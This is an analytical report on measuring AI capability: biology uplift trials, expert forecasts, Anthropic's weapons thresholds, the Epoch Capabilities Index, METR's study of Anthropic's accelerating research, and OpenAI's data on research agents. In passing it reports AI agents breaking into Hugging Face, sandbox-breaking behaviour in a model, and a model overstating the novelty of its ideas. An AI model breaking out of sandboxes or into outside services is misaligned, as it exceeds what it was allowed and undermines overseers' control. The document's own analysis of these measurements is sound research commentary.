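METR's post, by one of the trial's senior authors, adds that a trial like this measures a combination of what the model can do and how well people use it. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. More determined or experienced users could have got more out of the same models. But Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. This made success easier for both groups, so its effect on the success rates is clearer than its effect on the ratio between them.

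### A feasible plan on paper

AISI's best-known biology result looks much more alarming. It asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet (the confidence interval is 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is a different claim. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the same increase in odds can mean quite different increases in the success rate:

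| Success rate with internet only | Success rate with 4.7 times the odds | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

"Almost five times more likely" is accurate only if hardly anyone succeeded with the internet alone.

Some of the gap between AISI's result and the Active Site trial is therefore a matter of units. In the trial, the uplift ratio for cell culture was 1.25, which is 1.8 when expressed in odds. That is still far below 4.7, and the remaining gap probably comes from what the studies asked people to do:

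| | AISI | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A feasible written plan | Physical results in a laboratory |
| Task | Writing instructions for recovering a virus | Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus |
| Participants | People without a scientific background | Novices, 82% of them from science and engineering fields |
| Control group | Internet only | Internet only, with eight weeks of practice and unlimited attempts |

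Language models are good at writing instructions, and a beginner can hand in a model's plan almost unchanged, but in a laboratory the beginner also has to carry it out. The control groups also differed, although both were limited to the internet. Active Site's controls already knew more science, and they could watch a video, fail, and try again the next day. Internet access alone was therefore a stronger baseline for comparison with AI than it is when someone with no scientific background has to write a plan.

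The two findings are compatible, and they concern different threats. A trained technician who lacks only a plan would gain from the help AISI measured. A complete beginner would need help with both the plan and the practical work, so the Active Site trial is better evidence about beginners.

AISI also reports that beginners with AI have succeeded at hard tasks in its own laboratory studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between AI use and success in cell culture. In both cases participants chose how much to use AI, and keen participants may have asked more questions and also worked harder, so both results are weak evidence about whether using AI more helps.

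### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Experts have been wrong about both test scores and laboratory results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. It asked them to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT.

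Most participants expected that match to come after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late. Part of the error may have come from misjudging how close models already were. Nobody had yet run this comparison between models and teams of virologists, so the experts had to guess the current gap as well as how fast AI was closing it.

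When the institute asked people to predict the Active Site trial, they made the opposite mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. These were the median forecasts for completing the three core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI |
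|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates and virologists did worst. But the virologists' two median forecasts imply an uplift ratio of 1.3, close to what Hong and colleagues later estimated, while the superforecasters' imply a ratio of 2. The virologists greatly overestimated how often beginners would succeed, but they may have judged AI's contribution quite well. There were only 17 virologists, so this could easily be luck.

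People underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. The forecast of 1.5% depended on the test score being a good sign of real danger, and these errors are a reason to doubt that. When Parry and colleagues asked about a similar risk for 2028, after o3 had met the condition, the median was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it suggests that passing the milestone alarmed people less than the earlier forecast implied.

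Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts of a repeat trial with newer models. The median forecast for people with AI was a 7% success rate in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the rate without AI stayed at about 5%, a trial of the same size would probably miss even the 2030 difference. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would learn more from a repeat trial by measuring individual tasks and steps, as Hong and colleagues did retrospectively.

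Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models. Anthropic listed a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial" among its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but the Active Site trial remains the main evidence about practical laboratory work. The models used in that trial are now more than a year old. METR's post puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, which is small for an AI company, and argues for a new trial every six months.

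### How Anthropic judges its thresholds

Companies can't wait for such trials before each release. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, in which it judges the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

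Throughout 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest models met CB-1 but not CB-2. The judgement about CB-2 has become harder to defend. In June, Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In practice, most people face safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the widely available version of Anthropic's November model, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and has an older model answer instead. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions.

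Anthropic often decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by comparing it with the previous model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This method is reasonable for one release, but over many releases, modest improvements could add up to crossing the threshold without any of them looking decisive. Checking whether specific weaknesses remain reduces this risk somewhat. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so decisions from different months may not apply exactly the same standard.

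Anthropic had experts use Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems and submit reports for grading. Zvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Most participants said that without the model they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how novel its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

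Those working days are biology's closest equivalent to a time horizon. The figure nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, but extrapolating from that increase would be a mistake. A time horizon depends on whether a model completes its tasks, whereas these are estimates of the work behind reports that graders thought mostly infeasible. A model could raise the figure by producing longer reports that still wouldn't work.

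Zvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic doesn't say what higher number would have changed its decision. The objection is fair, and Anthropic could answer it by naming a feasibility score in advance. Outsiders probably can't check the decision by repeating the tests. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it could find dated from May.

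## Can many tests be combined into one scale, and does it show progress speeding up?

AI models soon reach the ceiling of any single capability test, but a capability index can keep tracking their progress by linking many tests. METR relied partly on such an index when it estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. What "twice as fast" means depends on how the index's scale works.

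### Comparing systems that never took the same test

Capability indices use item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian also applied to METR's tasks. Each system has an ability $C$, and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. It is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a system that can answer one can answer most of the others.

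Here is an invented example with three systems and two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| System | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Birch | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Cedar | not taken | 73% | 4 |

Ash took only the easy test and Cedar only the hard one, but Birch took both. On the easy test, Ash's ability equals the difficulty and Birch's is 2 units above it, so Birch is 2 units ahead of Ash. On the hard test, Birch's ability is 1 unit below the difficulty and Cedar's is 1 unit above it, so Cedar is 2 units ahead of Birch and 4 ahead of Ash. The formula also predicts that Ash would score 5% on the hard test and Cedar 98% on the easy one, so an evaluator can check the comparison by giving them those tests.

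The example is easy only because it assumes the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, Cedar would be just 1 unit ahead of Birch. Two scores per test cannot show which slope is right, so a real index needs many systems that have taken several of the same tests. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the recorded scores.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

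The research group Epoch AI publishes the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it, and Google DeepMind funded the project. The researchers used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible pairings. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer to make sure that the tests overlapped enough.

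The ability of the leading models rose roughly linearly, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the fit uses no information about dates. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1.60, and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is not true. Their formula still predicts scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. These differences probably arise because companies concentrate on different skills.

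This is a serious limitation for measuring dangerous capabilities. If a company trained a model heavily on hacking, the model could pull far ahead in that skill while its index score hardly changed. Evaluators could build a separate scale for each danger, but they would first have to know what each question tests. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* describes a way to find out by auditing benchmarks question by question.

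The scale is least certain at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the fit therefore overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. A new model that does well on one of them might score too high until more results come in. Epoch has since moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, and Barry presents this in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* as a way to get better-justified error margins. The appendices to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues include a modelling method for "MCI", presumably METR's own capability index. Its points would not be interchangeable with Epoch's unless somebody linked the two scales.

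### Converting points into hours

The zero and the unit of such a scale are conventions. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double every ability and difficulty and halve the slopes. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch then rescaled the index for publication, and GPT-5's ability of 2.65 became 150. A model with 165 points is therefore not "10% more capable" than GPT-5, because another rescaling could change the percentage.

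"Twice as fast" does not have this problem. Thirty points a year is twice 15, whatever unit Epoch chooses.

To give the numbers some practical meaning, Ho and colleagues matched them to METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and tested it on the rest. The match was good ($R^2$ was 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). The formula for a horizon in minutes is

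$$H = e^{3.69C-4.58}$$

The horizon doubles each time $C$ rises by $\ln 2/3.69$, or 0.19 units. At 0.55 units a year, it doubles 2.9 times a year, or about every four months. (The main text of the paper gives five months, but its footnote implies four.) On the published scale, about 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so at 15 points a year the horizon also doubles about every four months.

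Ho and colleagues chose the number 3.69 to make gains in ability match gains in METR's horizons, so the calculation largely reproduces METR's trend and doesn't independently confirm it. The good match does show that models with higher index scores also have longer horizons, in a regular pattern, but it cannot show that either measure tracks real work.

The conversion is also risky for newer models, because it is based on models with horizons of a few hours at most. Naam extends his criticism of extrapolated horizons to forecasts based on ECI scores. Ho and colleagues made such a forecast for October 2028, predicting a score of about 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula converts a score of 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, so these must be 168-hour weeks. In working time, the forecast is about a year or more, and assuming 40-hour weeks would underestimate it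 by a factor of four.

The choice of unit also changes how dramatic an acceleration sounds. Suppose that a model starts with a horizon of one hour:

| | Normal pace | Twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Index points gained in a year | 15 | 30 |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 4 months | 2 months |
| Horizon after a year | 8 hours | 64 hours |

In points, progress has doubled. In hours gained, it is nine times as fast (63 hours instead of 7).

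An index can also measure, in months, how far one company trails another. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months at the usual pace. But this lag depends on the pace as well as the gap, so if the leaders start improving twice as fast, a gap of 0.2 units shrinks to about two months even though no one has caught up. AISI's comparison with older closed models avoids this problem, but the lag it found for open-weight models was longer on a simulated network than on short tasks. An index that averages many kinds of test would hide that difference, and estimates of how far open or Chinese models trail can disagree simply because they use different tests.

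### Does AI capability have a good y-axis?

Anyone who says that AI progress has sped up assumes that a gain of ten points at the top of the chart's vertical axis is as large as a gain of ten points at the bottom. The objection is that no existing measure of AI capability has this property.

The distances between models on the index depend on its formula, which assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the scores would still show which model is better, but not by how much. Someone could then stretch the top of the scale and turn a steady trend into an acceleration.

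People who build benchmarks want them to separate the models that exist at the time, so each generation of tests depends on those models. A change in how people build tests could look like a change in AI. The slopes should correct for this, but only if the assumed curve is right.

The objection also applies to time horizons, even though they are measured in hours, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Horizons and the ECI both appear to have sped up in 2024, but this is not conclusive evidence that progress sped up in general, because both rely on automatically scored tasks. If companies got better at training models for such tasks in 2024, both measures would have risen faster even if performance on messier work had not.

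Many questions about danger need only the order of the models, not an evenly spaced scale. For example, an evaluator can test whether a system can take over a simulated network without such a scale, and the date when a system first succeeds doesn't depend on the scale used. Uneven spacing is a bigger problem for claims about acceleration. The close match between ability and horizons doesn't support these claims, because a flaw shared by both measures would also produce a close match. Trying different benchmarks and curves helps a little, since an acceleration that appears with only one of them is probably an artefact. Real evidence of acceleration would have to come from something other than automatically scored tests.

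A badly spaced scale can show an acceleration that isn't real, but a test can also hide a real one if models already score near the maximum. In mathematics, METR found that the rise in test scores had not sped up much, although models had begun to solve famous open problems.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on its study from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models, but it still had far more access than outsiders usually get.

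The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic's models have gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The range in METR's overall judgement is wider, at 1.3 to 3, which makes sense because a confidence interval covers noise in the scores but not doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

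Some of the speed-up appears only in models Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased systems, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. Anthropic had already reported a factor of 1.7 in the system card for a public model, Haiku 5.5. Infobae says METR got a higher figure because it included newer models Anthropic had not yet released.

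Including unreleased models is sensible if the question is how fast a company is moving, but analysts then have to date models consistently. A model finishes training some time before the public can use it. If an analyst dated older models by their release and newer ones by the end of training, the recent line would look too steep. If the delay were two months and the true pace a constant 15 points a year, the newest model would appear two months early, and the past year would seem to contain 14 months of progress, a false speed-up of about 17%. That is too small to explain a factor of 1.9, but it would explain most of the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.

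Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says almost every version came out near two. Both can be true if the extreme values come from a few unusual choices of method. METR also thinks that its baseline, the pace before October 2025, may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter faster than that baseline, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

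The factor also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been behind its rivals and has been catching up. In that case, Anthropic's progress has sped up, but the world's best AI systems have not advanced as quickly as Anthropic's chart suggests. METR also suggests that rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would have made Anthropic look further behind than it was.

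METR's time horizons provide a rough check. If horizons normally double every four months and Anthropic's index now rises 1.9 times as fast as normal, horizons for Anthropic's models should double about every two months. The latest reported doubling time for public models is 3.6 months. That figure includes other companies' models and leaves out Anthropic's unreleased ones, so it doesn't refute METR's estimate, but it gives no sign that the whole field has doubled its pace.

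The philosopher Toby Ord raised what Rodriguez considers the strongest objection. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, Ord finds progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. On a scale that used to rise 15 points a year, METR's factor of 1.9 means a gain of 28.5 points since October 2025. Ord's reading would attribute about 21 of those points to faster growth and 7.5 to the jump. Over the coming year, METR's factor would bring nearly six more doublings of the horizon, and Ord's about four.

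Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores are just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. He may well be right, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But outsiders cannot see that evidence, so they cannot follow a dispute that depends on it.

### How much of it is due to AI?

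METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, since the line turns upward in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

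Employees told METR that AI mostly assists them and does little research fully on its own. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

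One reason is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this the basis of a different account. He uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

Labour includes the work of both people and AI. R&D compute is the computing power that runs experiments, which is different from the training compute that METR ruled out. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute as well. Applied to METR's factor of 1.9, the equation gives:

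| Labour | R&D compute | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Normal | 1.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 3.2 times | Normal | 1.9 times |

If labour and compute both rose 1.9-fold, extra labour alone would account for 0.42 of the 0.9 speed-up, or 47%. This agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The employees' answers also need not contradict METR's result, because under the same equation, even if AI multiplied all research labour by 12, progress would be only about four times as fast without more compute.

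Tadepalli does not deny that Anthropic sped up. Rodriguez says he tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. Tadepalli's disagreement with METR is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had given it more to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, and one could fairly credit AI with nearly all of the speed-up. But anyone forecasting the next two years has to separate labour from compute, because copies of a better model can supply more research labour quickly, whereas more R&D compute requires money and chips. The distinction also matters for policy, since Tadepalli argues that his account favours rules that restrict R&D compute.

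METR saw no major bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not very confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended on what it removed. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's draft, which was about 100 pages long, as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

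Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

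This is a reasonable argument for withholding a recipe, but a less convincing one for ruling out a private check of METR's reasoning by an independent party. A second group with the same access could do that without publishing anything sensitive. Its agreement would be valuable because, as METR acknowledges, much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

### A threshold at a factor of two

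The exact size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic has set a threshold for it. According to Rodriguez, the threshold is reached when AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative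 than "less than two".

METR is right about the wording. "Not yet" was a defensible best guess, but it conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. If we treat METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution around 1.9, the chance that the true factor was above 2 is roughly 40%.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

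The objection about the y-axis is also unusually serious for this threshold. "Two years of progress in one" compares a gain near the top of the scale with a gain lower down, so Anthropic has to assume that the scale's steps are equal in both places. A hacking threshold can avoid this assumption by referring to something a model either does or doesn't do.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic now says, in its latest filing for a stock market listing, that it has crossed the line, judging by the current pace and by what it expects from its next models. In the filing, Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications but does not announce any measures in response.

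## Why do test results and records of real work disagree about AI research?

When METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, it measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones notes. AI companies can also measure how well AI does when their own researchers give it real work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published such measurements in 2026, and the results were far worse than benchmarks would suggest. By one calculation, OpenAI's agents should reliably complete tasks that take a person a full working day, but in practice the limit is about 15 minutes.

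### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's researchers delegate work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains how the company grades the results. An automated classifier judges whether the agent succeeded at the tasks researchers requested. OpenAI sorts the tasks into bands by the estimated time a person would need. It counts only tasks whose real outcome it can establish, and it omits any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

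A November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports these success rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing code for inference (running finished models). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

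This spread makes the rise since March harder to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. If monitoring made up a fifth of all tasks and inference code the rest, the overall success rate would be 36%. If monitoring grew to half, the rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of the increase. In its September report, OpenAI had found notable growth in monitoring and technical help, where agents do best, but also that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level work, which would lower the success rate. The change in the mix of tasks could therefore have exaggerated the improvement or hidden some of it.

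The two OpenAI reports also seem to count success differently. In September, OpenAI said that over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so it was counting tasks that agents finished with help. The November figures are for agents working on their own. Combining the two series might therefore show a slowdown that didn't happen.

The difference also helps explain why OpenAI could announce an automated "research intern" in September. OpenAI said this system could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it works under human direction, and a system that can do some tasks of that length may still fail at most of them.

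### Sixteen minutes against nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the field data into time horizons. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google DeepMind published a chart much like OpenAI's with its Gemini Argon model, but only for one period. Naam then uses ECI scores to estimate the 80% horizons on METR's tasks, with the rule of thumb that five ECI points double the horizon. These estimates are about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons from the field data.

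Those benchmark horizons are extrapolations. The last point on the METR chart that Naam uses is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, and 8.8 hours is just over one doubling beyond it. The estimate is still plausible, because the best models reportedly have a 50% horizon of about a working week on METR's November tasks. If their 80% horizon is a quarter of that, as it was for Mythos Preview, it is about 10 hours. An error of five ECI points would change Naam's ratio only by a factor of two, so errors in the conversion can't explain most of the gap.

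Naam's figures for real work are less certain, because researchers sometimes give an agent an ambiguous or impossible request and the agent's tools sometimes fail. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But an 80% standard is very sensitive to such failures. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete about 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 80%, so it has no 80% horizon. The adjustment applies to OpenAI's figure, which may partly explain why Google's is lower.

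The task times may also describe different people. METR's are for people new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI's September report refers only to the estimated time "a human" would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume an employee who already knows the code, a 16-minute task could take a newcomer up to 160 minutes. A tenfold correction would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to 3.3 and Google's from 41 to 4.1.

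| Gap between benchmark and real work | Doublings | Delay at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 33 times (OpenAI) | 5.0 | 20 months |
| 41 times (Google) | 5.4 | 21 months |
| 3.3 times (OpenAI, largest correction) | 1.7 | 7 months |
| 4.1 times (Google, largest correction) | 2.0 | 8 months |

Naam is right that a factor of ten doesn't close the gap, but it could account for more than half of the delay. If OpenAI's estimates are already based on a newcomer, they need no correction and the full gap remains.

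Random errors in the time estimates would also shorten the 80% horizon. Agents will fail more of the classifier's "15-minute" tasks if some really take two hours, and pass more of its "four-hour" tasks if some take only 30 minutes. Success then appears to fall more gradually as tasks get longer, so it drops to 80% at a shorter task length, even if the 50% horizon is about right.

### Is the gap growing?

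Naam accepts that a constant gap between test results and real work would push forecast dates back without changing the slope of the trend. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon in real work rose far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

Four months is a short time to judge a trend with a doubling time of about four months, and these months were unusual at OpenAI. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with more restrictions. In August it limited researchers' use of Astra, then its strongest model, to more secure environments. These changes may have held back success rates, but OpenAI has not reported by how much.

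OpenAI's figures for March and October allow a rough check over a longer period. The midpoints of OpenAI's two bands, on a logarithmic scale, are 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, which are exactly one doubling apart. The difference between the bands' log odds of success in each month is therefore $\beta$, the steepness of METR's logistic curve:

$$\beta_{\text{March}} = \ln\frac{0.23}{0.77} - \ln\frac{0.13}{0.87} \approx 0.69$$

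$$\beta_{\text{October}} = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} \approx 0.46$$

The curve became flatter because agents improved more on the longer tasks. An analyst can accept this change or treat it as noise and use the average, 0.58, for both months. A shared $\beta$ worked better on METR's data, which is an argument for the average. The choice has a large effect on the 80% horizon:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
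|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, separate curves | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 50% horizon, shared $\beta$ | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| 80% horizon, separate curves | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% horizon, shared $\beta$ | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

At 50% success, the horizon in real work grew about as fast as horizons on tests. METR's best 50% horizon rose from about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, to about 40 hours in the autumn. The ratio of those figures to OpenAI's real-work horizons rose from 14 to 18 with separate curves, or fell from 19 to 16 with a shared one. The comparison is crude because METR changed its tasks in between and Opus 4.6 is not an OpenAI model, but it shows no sign of a rapidly widening gap.

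Naam may be right about the horizon at 80% success. It barely moved when the curves were fitted separately, but quadrupled when they shared a $\beta$. Both calculations extrapolate from tasks of at least two hours to tasks of a few minutes, so success rates on short tasks would be better evidence.

Naam's adjustment for impossible tasks matters for his claim about growth as well as for the size of the gap, because the share of impossible tasks affects the slope. If a tenth of all tasks were impossible in both months, then with separate curves the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would have risen from 15 minutes to 26, a doubling time of about nine months. If a fifth were impossible, it would have risen from 19 minutes to 44, a doubling time of about six months.

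Performance on tests therefore differs greatly from performance in real work, but these figures don't establish that the two improve at different rates. If researchers increasingly delegated tasks that suit the agents, the real improvement was slower than the table suggests, which would support Naam's case.

### Unreliable agents can still save time

Agents can be useful for tasks longer than their 80% horizon. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. At a 46% success rate, delegating saves about an hour on average. The saving disappears if mistakes are hard to spot, and OpenAI's researchers complain of work that looks finished but needs a lot of correction.

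Researchers still value the agents highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months.

Despite this enthusiasm, OpenAI's measured rate of progress has not come close to doubling so far. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, so even this 17% difference may not be real.

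### Why automatic scoring favours what models practise

AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. This works best when a program can do the scoring, because training needs a huge number of scores. Newsroom America notes that mathematics and coding suit this method, but choosing a research direction does not, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

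Benchmark designers prefer automatic scoring for similar reasons, so they tend to test the kind of work models train on. Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring limits the format of solutions and tends to reduce the need for value judgements. To see how this could affect the trend, suppose that a program can score half of a researcher's tasks. Over a year, an agent's success rate rises from 40% to 80% on that half and from 20% to 30% on the other. A benchmark built from the first half shows success doubling, but success across all the tasks rises only from 30% to 55%.

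Test designers also choose tasks by difficulty. METR said in a January note that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Scores on tasks chosen this way will probably rise quickly. Designers are less likely to include work that they think models won't be able to do for ten years, so slow progress on that work would not affect the trend.

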